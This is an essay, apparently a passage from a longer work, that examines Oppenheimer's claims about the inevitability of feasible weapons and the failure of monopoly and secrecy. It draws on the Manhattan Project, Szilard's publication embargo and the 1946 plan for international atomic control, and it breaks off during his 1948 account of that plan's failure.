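# Oppenheimer on why feasible weapons get built and why monopoly and secrecy fail

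## Oppenheimer and the claims that carry his name

J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was an American theoretical physicist. From 1943 to 1945 he directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed and made the first atomic bombs, and for most of the following decade he advised the US government on nuclear weapons. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, revoked his security clearance. People still quote him for the ideas that somebody will build any weapon known to be possible and that neither a monopoly on it nor secrecy about it can last.

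### From Berkeley to the 1954 hearing

Oppenheimer described his life in *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), a letter to Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager. He wrote it to defend himself, so he had a stake in how it presented his politics, but it is a good guide to dates and posts. He grew up in New York, went to Harvard, and took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1927, when quantum theory was new. From 1929 he taught at both Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology. At Berkeley he built what became the country's largest school of advanced study in theoretical physics. He read no newspapers and first voted in 1936. Then the Depression, the persecution of Jews in Germany and the Spanish Civil War drew him into left-wing causes. He gave money for Spain through Communist channels but always denied joining the party.

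In the spring of 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton asked Oppenheimer to take charge of work on the bomb itself, which then consisted of experiments scattered across several places. Oppenheimer concluded that this scattering caused waste and error because the groups could not talk to one another, and he pressed for a single laboratory. Los Alamos opened in early 1943. It was fenced, its mail was censored and its telephones were monitored, but the scientists inside could talk freely with one another. By the spring of 1945 it had almost 4,000 members. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and Oppenheimer resigned as director in October. He became famous as the inventor of the bomb, "more widely, I well knew, than the facts warranted". He described his part as understanding, encouraging, suggesting and deciding.

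Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, from 1947 to 1952. The committee met about thirty times in those years and made improving atomic weapons its top priority, so it is too simple to call him an opponent of the arms race. In October 1949 it advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman rejected this advice in January 1950, and Oppenheimer wrote that the committee never reopened the question.

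The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 on charges that cited both his old left-wing associations and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, a four-week closed hearing followed in April and May 1954, and the Commission formally revoked his clearance in June. It published a censored transcript that month, and the department, which inherited the Commission's records, released the full text sixty years later. On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision.

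### Fission, fusion and fissile material

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. In certain heavy atoms, a neutron striking the nucleus causes fission, which releases energy and more neutrons that can split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while in a fission bomb it grows out of control almost instantly. The bomb that destroyed much of Hiroshima released as much energy as about fifteen thousand tons of TNT.

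Fusion joins light nuclei, in practice forms of hydrogen, and also releases energy. It needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, which a fission explosion can supply. Oppenheimer and a small group at Berkeley were studying that possibility in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed. A hydrogen bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but a country has had to master fission before it could build one.

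Very few substances will sustain the runaway reaction. One is uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically the same as the rest, so separating it takes large, elaborate plants. Another is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and is made in reactors. Producing these fissile materials is the slow part of making a bomb. In a September 1947 lecture to military officers and diplomats, later included in *The Open Mind* (1955), Oppenheimer said that no country could arm itself with atomic weapons in a hurry. He thought that producing an adequate stockpile in a single year would put unbearable strain on parts of the American economy, and he doubted that the country could spare the electric power.

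In a talk of November 1945, printed as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), Oppenheimer said that bombs would be far cheaper for a country that seriously set out to repeat the wartime work. The United States had spent two billion dollars on the project and dropped two bombs, which works out to a billion dollars each. He said this figure was too high by a factor of about a thousand for such a country, which puts the cost at roughly a million dollars a bomb. Most of the wartime money had gone into the first plants and the first mistakes. He added that any working reactor is a potential source of weapon material, if not always a convenient one, so a country that builds reactors for electricity or research has already done some of the work needed for a bomb.

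This matters for the claims about secrecy and monopoly because a government could have every relevant document and still be years from a weapon if it lacked the material to make one.

### Three claims that often pass for one

The *feasibility claim* is that a weapon or technology known to be possible will get built. The *monopoly claim* is that the first country or company to have a technology cannot remain the only one for long. The *secrecy claim* is that withholding knowledge delays rivals only briefly and harms those who withhold it.

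Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A country may build a feasible weapon and remain its only owner because nobody else can afford it or wants it. A weapon may spread even if its makers keep every secret, because a second team may work out the same physics independently. A monopoly may survive even after the knowledge has leaked everywhere, because other countries lack the fissile material. And a weapon that everybody understands may never be built.

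Oppenheimer himself distinguished keeping secrets from keeping a lead. In the 1947 lecture he wanted the United States to stay ahead in atomic energy, but he denied that sitting on its knowledge and its stockpile would keep it there. He compared the field to an open-book examination in which the answers are not in the books, so the result depends on the candidate's competence. If he was right, secrecy helps little, but a country can still hold its lead for years by being better at the work.

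The strong form of the feasibility claim is that a feasible weapon always gets built. The weak form is that it gets built when rivalry, money and a willing team are also present. The remarks that people quote sound like the strong form. In his farewell speech at Los Alamos, which the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), Oppenheimer called the making of the bomb "an organic necessity". In his testimony of April 1954, which Richard Polenberg (2002) included in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. But both remarks are about what attracts scientists. They account for the willing team, but not for the rivalry or the money, which came to two billion dollars for the atomic bomb.

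Oppenheimer made his claims about nations conditional. In the farewell speech he said that atomic bombs would be universal "if people wish to make them universal", and two weeks later he said that atomic armament would not ruin "any people that want it". By 1953 he was writing that the growth of the American arsenal was "not inevitable", since it would have stopped if Congress had refused the money. On this evidence the weak form is much closer to his view than the strong one, which comes in large part from quoting him out of context.

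### Prediction and excuse

"It will be built anyway" can be a forecast or a plea that nobody who helped is to blame, and the two are easily confused. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History introduces excerpts on its page *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* by writing that Oppenheimer "justified pursuit of an atomic bomb as inevitable", which turns the forecast into a justification.

Oppenheimer's record on this point is mixed. In *Atomic Weapons* he said that he and his colleagues had made something evil by all the standards they grew up with, and he spoke of their part in making it possible. Two years later, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that "the physicists have known sin". People who believe they had no choice do not usually talk that way. Yet the same lecture also gives some support to anyone looking for an excuse. In it he called the scientist's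 responsibility for the fruits of his work "very modest" and said that attempts to exercise it had achieved little and would continue to do so. He argued that the scientist's true responsibility was to keep his science sound and to communicate what he found.

Still, the forecast that a feasible weapon will get built does not by itself excuse the people who build it. To clear himself, a builder has to show that his refusal would not have changed when the weapon arrived, who had it first, or what the owner did with it. A three-year delay, for example, could mean that a bomb arrives after a war has ended rather than during it. Belief in the forecast may also help make it true, if talented people join a project because they think refusing is pointless.

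### What would count against each claim

To refute the strong feasibility claim, it is enough to find one clear case of a weapon that competent people judged feasible and some government could afford, but that nobody built. The case needs a time limit, or a defender of the claim can always say that the weapon will be built later. It also needs a judgment of feasibility from the period itself, since such judgments change. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Later calculations at Los Alamos made the prospects look far worse, and then new inventions made them look very good. Someone who called the weapon impossible after those calculations but before the inventions would have been reporting the best evidence available.

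The weak form is harder to refute, and a circular definition would make it impossible to refute. If "a willing team" means a team that went ahead, then every weapon that nobody built lacked a willing team by definition. The evidence of willingness has to come from before the outcome, such as a laboratory's request for permission or a military service's request for a budget. A counterexample is a case where rivalry, money and such a team were all present, and still nobody built the weapon. Weapons that a country built and later gave up are a separate category. They don't contradict the feasibility claim, but they count against the more pessimistic belief that a weapon, once built, is permanent.

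The word "long" makes the monopoly claim hard to test. A first owner who stays alone for decades refutes the claim only if at least one capable rival was trying to catch up. Whether a lead of a few years is long also depends on what one compares it with. In 1953 Oppenheimer guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in atomic weapons. An engineer might call that a comfortable margin, but Oppenheimer called it small comfort because he was comparing it with the time that deep political change would take. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a single second owner is enough to make it true and it implies nothing about later ones.

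Oppenheimer's claim about secrecy has two parts, which need separate tests. The first is that secrecy does not delay a rival for long, and a rival who lost many years for lack of knowledge would be a counterexample. This is hard to show in the nuclear case, because such a rival is usually short of fissile material too, and one has to work out which shortage caused the delay. The second is that secrecy harms the project it protects, and this part fails if a secret project turns out to have lost nothing by its secrecy. Oppenheimer expected a loss for practical reasons. Outsiders cannot offer ideas on a problem they have never heard of, and he suspected that what the government was guarding in 1947 included "some ideas that aren't right". He still allowed exceptions, and thought it uncontroversial to keep secret the design of the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.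 One secret worth keeping therefore does not refute him, and the fair test is whether secrecy as a general policy did more harm than good.

### His main texts, 1945 to 1954

- November 2, 1945: the farewell speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, an early source for all three claims.
- November 16, 1945: *Atomic Weapons*, a talk to the American Philosophical Society on how cheap the bomb would become and what it meant for science.
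- Early 1946: the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the work of a State Department committee and its panel of consultants, on which he served. It proposed international control, meaning one international authority for all dangerous atomic work.
- May 16, 1946: "Atomic Explosives", a defense of that plan, with his doubts about treaties that rest on a ban or on inspection alone.
- September 17, 1947: "Atomic Energy as a Contemporary Problem", on balancing openness against security once Soviet agreement had become unlikely.
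- November 25, 1947: "Physics in the Contemporary World", on what scientists are and are not responsible for.
- December 11, 1948: "The Open Mind", on keeping secrecy and coercion to a minimum while the United States, with misgivings, was rearming in secret.
- October 1949: the General Advisory Committee's report on the hydrogen bomb, a joint text whose eight signatories all opposed a crash program.
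- February 17, 1953: "Atomic Weapons and American Policy", a lecture that became an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, asking the government to give the public and its allies the basic facts of the arms race.
- March 4, 1954: the letter to Nichols, *Oppenheimer Replies*, with his account of his life and of the 1949 advice.
- April 13, 1954: the "technically sweet" testimony, under oath, on the second day of the hearing.

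## Building the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The United States tested a fission bomb on July 16, 1945. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that all five major powers in the war (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) had started work toward such a bomb, but only the United States had one when the war ended. All five had access to the basic physics, so something else must explain the difference. The main candidates are fear of Germany, money, and the momentum of a project already under way.

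### From fission to the chain reaction

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements, and other physicists also failed to recognize fission for four years. A bomb needs a chain reaction, which depends on how many neutrons each fission releases. By Ord's account, the only physicists who had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons before 1939 were Leo Szilard, in 1933, and Lev Landau, in 1934. Early in 1939, after Hahn published, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently, within about a week of one another.

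At this stage, physicists pursued the research almost entirely because it was feasible. The experiments were small, and no government had asked for them. If one physicist had kept quiet, another would soon have had the same idea.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to keep the idea from spreading. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists correctly thought the chain reactions he had in mind were unworkable, and they suspected that he wanted to make money.

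When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his worries to Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's 1976 reconstruction of the episode from letters and interviews. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

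On February 2 Szilard wrote to Joliot that bombs might be possible, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for secrecy. Fermi agreed to go with the majority, and the journal held the papers back.

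On March 31 the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan he and Szilard had drafted. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan quickly won support, and Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it in Britain. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and the organizers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought it would be hard to keep important results from military experts.

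Joliot's group refused. It cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then that Joliot favored publishing now. In a letter to Szilard dated April 19, Joliot gave what he said were his only reasons. He supported an agreement in principle, but it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the research, and articles in France and abroad had already explained the energy that fission might release.

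Weart adds other reasons for publishing from the French team's later recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The group thought that bombs were many years away, if possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner. It needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for that work, and it doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. It also believed, wrongly, that the American press had already reported the crucial finding. The recollections are probably the fuller account. Rivalry between laboratories, rather than countries, broke the embargo. The French could not check whether others were keeping quiet, and would lose the credit if somebody else published.

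On April 22 *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The estimate convinced many physicists. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. On April 29 German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

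### What physicists later withheld

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans went on. The US government declined to intervene. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already started to, and others gradually joined him:

- Szilard held back his own paper, finished in February 1940, on how to build a nuclear reactor.
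- Fermi, at the request of a senior colleague, kept secret his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that carbon would do.
- Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that neutrons would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could fission. This was plutonium.

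In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without seeing its relevance to bombs. Other scientists, some as far away as Britain, protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded the journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to print.

Fermi's carbon measurement is the secret most likely to have delayed a rival. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite, the form of carbon that reactors use, in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans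 noticed. Nobody can know whether they would have paid more attention to Fermi. The case for Turner's paper is weaker, because German scientists had the same idea in July 1940, about two months after he did. The Soviet project learned of plutonium only in 1943, through spies. Censorship itself gave Soviet physicists a clue, because they noticed in 1940 that prominent American names were disappearing from the journals.

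Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts to keep sensitive results out of print for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently checked them. Grace found that Szilard withheld many results and encouraged others to do the same. She concluded that this probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events could have gone, but that it may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz calls this a limited or ambiguous success at best.

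That seems a fair verdict, which makes the episode a poor test of the secrecy claim. Germany lacked fissile material and the plants to make it, so it might well have been late even if it had known Fermi's number.

### How the American government came to pay

Szilard also wanted the American government to act, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt's administration set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, but it achieved very little. From then until late 1942 the United States spent about $15 million on work on the bomb. Grace concluded that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration of that work.

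In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need one to ten kilograms of pure uranium-235 and would explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Physicists had previously been thinking of bombs made from tons of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls sent their result to the British government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing it, and the government formed a group of scientists called the MAUD Committee to check it. After the memorandum, the main obstacle was separating enough uranium-235.

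James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, did some of the experiments at Liverpool. In April 1969 he told the historian Charles Weiner that this work had shown that a bomb was feasible (*Interview of James Chadwick*). In a session three days later, he recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a bomb "was not only possible—it was inevitable" (excerpted in Today in Science History, *Sir James Chadwick Quotes*). He said he started taking sleeping pills then and had taken them every night since.

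There is no reason to doubt Chadwick's fear, but he was recalling it 28 years later, when he knew how things had turned out. In the spring of 1941 no government had committed anything like the money a bomb would take. He had good evidence that the physics worked and that others could repeat it. This made it likely that some country would eventually build a bomb, but it was much weaker evidence that any country would have one by 1945.

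The committee's report went to Washington in 1941, and Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the results, and both pressed for a much larger effort. The British also corrected the Americans' basic error of considering, for two years, only slow-neutron bombs, which would have blown apart before much of the uranium could react. Whatever Briggs's reasons, his handling of the report is an early example of the harm Oppenheimer expected from secrecy, because people who could have used the information did not have it.

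Large-scale spending on the atomic bomb began only in 1942, when the United States was at war and had a credible case that the bomb would work. Fear of a German bomb was a key motive for both the British and the American projects, but it dated from 1939 and does not explain the timing. In September 1942 the army officer Leslie Groves took charge, and the project received the highest priority. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

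Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion by August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and roughly half a million worked on it at some point. Most of the money went into producing fissile material, with about 60 percent going to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mainly for separating uranium, and 20 percent to the plutonium plant at Hanford. Los Alamos received only 4 percent. The whole project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent three times as much on tanks. Still, Congress seems unlikely to have paid this much in peacetime for something that scientists could not promise would work.

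The project also had enough money to survive mistakes. Groves's organization worked on several methods of separating uranium isotopes and on a plutonium bomb at the same time. The scientists then discovered that plutonium would fizzle in a simple design that fired one piece of material into another, so they switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had the uranium bomb.

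### The German project

Germany had a military fission project by the spring of 1939 and was soon at war, but it ended the war without even a working reactor.

Some of the reasons Germany did not build a bomb were technical. After ruling out graphite, the Germans depended on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans arranged the uranium in their test reactors in layers, although a lattice of separate lumps works much better. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a sustained chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. They also seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. Hitler's persecution had driven many Jewish physicists out of Europe, and some of them, including Peierls and Teller, worked on the American bomb.

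The Americans and the British made serious mistakes too, including the two years lost on slow neutrons and a British mismeasurement of graphite like the German one. But they corrected each other, and after 1942 the Americans could afford to try every approach. The German project never had more than moderate support, and Ord suggests that slow progress on the reactor may have led officials to lower its priority. He compares funding a bomb project to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that spent too little would lose its money and have no bomb, and before 1945 nobody knew how much was enough.

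Germany therefore fits the weak form of the feasibility claim, because it had a powerful rival and scientists at work, but the state never committed the money. The German case does not refute the strong form, since another country built the bomb and the German government collapsed after six years. It does show that a country can know about fission and have strong reasons to want a bomb, yet not have one within a few years.

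### Rotblat and the momentum of the project

The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German project for most of the war, so their fear of it went largely untested. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked with Chadwick in England before both went to Los Alamos, left the American project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the American bomb.

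If fear of Germany had been the main reason scientists stayed at Los Alamos, more of them would probably have left. Some may not have known how far behind the Germans were, and the war with Japan still gave them a military reason to continue. But the money already spent also made the project harder to stop. About half of the money was spent in 1944, and roughly two thirds went into construction. Stopping at the end of 1944 would have saved comparatively little and left the government with enormous factories and no weapon. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists went on to test a bomb in July.

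Fear of Germany therefore explains the start of the project much better than its end.

### "An organic necessity"

In his farewell speech of November 2, 1945, Oppenheimer explained why people had worked on the bomb. He began with the fear that the enemy would get it first and that without it the war might be very long or impossible to win. He said this fear wore off a little once victory looked certain. Some people joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. Others argued that the world should know what was possible instead of living under an unrealized threat, and that people would be readiest to deal with it right after a terrible war. Some also felt that the bomb was less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed it. Oppenheimer thought all of this was true and that he had probably said it all himself at one time or another.

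Oppenheimer then said that the real reason for building the bomb was that the work was "an organic necessity". He argued that scientists cannot stop such a thing because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible.

This plausibly explains why physicists wanted to know whether a chain reaction would work. It is less convincing as an explanation of why they built the bomb, partly because of what Oppenheimer said elsewhere in the speech. He told his colleagues that atomic weapons involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel any of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from the work. He also said it was in many ways accidental that scientists had played such a large part in making the weapons. If the aim was to understand nature, most of the reward had come by 1939, before anyone had built a factory.

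Scientific curiosity also doesn't explain why a government paid for the bomb. Physicists in all five countries were curious, but in the United States their work had received only $15 million by late 1942. Large funding came when officials wanted a weapon for a war they were already fighting. Even for scientists, "cannot stop" is too strong. Breit's committee stopped American physicists from publishing, which many of them considered a basic duty, and Rotblat left the project.

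### "Because it was possible to find them"

Oppenheimer also claimed that the deep things in science are found not because they are useful but "because it was possible to find them". Richard Rhodes made the sentence famous by using it as an epigraph in his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The quotation dictionary at Today in Science History traces it to page 11 of that book and cites no text by Oppenheimer. The sentence is not in the farewell speech or in *Atomic Weapons*, the lecture Oppenheimer gave two weeks later, although he did call knowledge "a good in itself" in the lecture. Where and when he first said or wrote it is unclear, so treating it as a comment on the decision to build the bomb is risky.

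According to the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview*, recorded in 2013, Rhodes said that the principles behind scientific research made the bomb inevitable. The sentence he chose as an epigraph makes a weaker claim. It fits the discovery of fission better than the building of the bomb, because Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a weapon. Oppenheimer did not think the bomb was one of the deep things in science, and the American government paid for it because it expected the bomb to be useful.

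## The plan for international control, 1946

If other countries were going to get the bomb anyway, the United States could guard its knowledge for as long as possible, ask all countries to sign a ban, or put the dangerous parts of the work under their joint ownership. Oppenheimer favored joint ownership and led the drafting of a plan for it in early 1946. Some of the plan's ideas came from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had gone along with Szilard's publication pact in 1939 despite his doubts.

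### Bohr's case for openness

Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, about a year before the first test. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early proposals for controlling the bomb, Bohr urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. In a July 1944 memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of a postwar arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, or what would happen to raw materials and existing plants.

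Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took Bohr's advice. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had persuaded Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk.

Bohr had more success at Los Alamos. In his farewell speech of November 1945, Oppenheimer credited him with helping the scientists there to conclude that a profound change in relations between nations was the only solution. He then suggested four points for a first agreement:

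- Everyone would treat the agreement as temporary and reconsider it within a year or two.
- A joint atomic energy commission would develop peaceful uses, with powers that heads of state could not review.
- Governments would set up machinery that more or less forced them to exchange scientists and students.
- Nobody would make bombs.

Oppenheimer disliked stopping at a ban. He mocked people who wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and then go back to "a good, clean war", and he hoped that joint work on atomic energy would be a "pilot plant" for ending war. He also thought the United States should not settle the question of secrecy alone, or only with Britain. But he did not say how to tell whether a country was secretly making bombs.

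### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the federal Tennessee Valley Authority; three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies; and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, taught the others how the technology worked. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out the consultants' unanimous plan.

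The consultants started from the premise that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons, as the American, British and Canadian governments had declared in November 1945. They admitted that this was controversial, because many people thought no other country could match the American effort. They answered that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, that a bomb needed the same industry countries were building to raise their living standards, and that the incentive to catch up was overwhelming. They wrote that the situation would change profoundly in five to twenty years. That range was very wide for a government deciding what to give up, since a twenty-year monopoly is worth far more than a five-year one.

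Other governments would need some secret theoretical information before they could judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this information might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build bombs in five years, and would make little difference to a slower program. It doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could manage five years. The estimate did not cover industrial know-how or the construction of the bomb, which the United States would withhold until later stages. It therefore supports the view that withholding theory delays other countries only slightly, but it cannot be used to judge the value of withholding everything else.

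The consultants first tried to design an inspection system to enforce a ban, and they concluded that inspection alone could not do it. Much of the work needed to make a bomb from uranium ore is also needed to produce electric power. Under a ban, a country could lawfully run a reactor that made plutonium, and inspectors would have to find out how the country intended to use it.

Inspection would also be an enormous job. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A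 country that suspected its neighbor of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret program.

### What the authority would own

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from individual countries altogether. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were obtaining raw materials, producing fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. Countries and companies would no longer have the right to:

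- prospect for, mine or refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, which reactors can convert into bomb material;
- enrich uranium, meaning raise its share of uranium-235;
- run reactors that made plutonium, or plants that extracted it;
- do research on atomic explosives.

A new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and production plants, and own the fissile material they produced. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and lease fuel for small research reactors and eventually for power stations. The authority would also study weapons, so that nobody trying to evade the rules would know more than it did.

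Ownership by the authority would have made inspection much simpler. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to follow the ore and prove that somebody had misused it. If only the authority could mine, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and opening one would itself be a danger signal.

The plan depended on a distinction between knowledge and material. The consultants thought that any effort to suppress scientific inquiry was "doomed to failure", but that nobody could make a bomb without uranium and that rich deposits were rare enough to watch. Oppenheimer therefore put his name to a plan that assumed governments could prevent bombs from being built. That assumption fits badly with the strong form of his claim that feasible weapons get built.

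The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, because the consultants did not expect UN guards to protect a plant from the country it stood in. If one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would be impossible to miss, and other countries could use that year to prepare. This protection depended on fissile material being slow to make and on the authority keeping only small stocks of anything ready for a bomb.

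The weakest part of the plan was denaturing. The consultants believed the authority could mix uranium-235 or plutonium with something that would spoil it for bombs but not for power stations. They acknowledged that a country could undo this with a large effort, and guessed that turning the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs would take two or three years. Other scientists and General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and sat on Acheson's committee, soon criticized the idea. According to the Department of State's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves gathered leading scientists from the project to assess how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that relying on it was a mistake. The consultants had expected that countries might run about half of any large atomic power industry themselves, using denatured fuel. Without denaturing,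 the authority would have had to run those power stations too, or accept much shorter warning that a country was making bombs.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and changed it. He opened his speech to the commission on June 14, 1946, by saying that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

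The original version of the plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block a penalty in the UN Security Council. He gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining.

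The veto became the main point of dispute, although it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war, without needing the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban instead. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. This was close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected, but with even less inspection.

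Each proposal required the other side to take the first large risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted the publicity, and hoped to learn about the American program. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as a veto. The post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, on the discussion site LessWrong, dates the end of the negotiations to 1949 and of the commission to 1952. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer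 had already given up and gone to see Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

### Oppenheimer's account of the failure

In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, an article in the January issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Oppenheimer (1948) tried to explain what had gone wrong. He had helped write the plan, so he had a reason to blame the Soviet Union. He called its refusal to cooperate "a most essential part of a true answer", but he spent much of the article on American mistakes.

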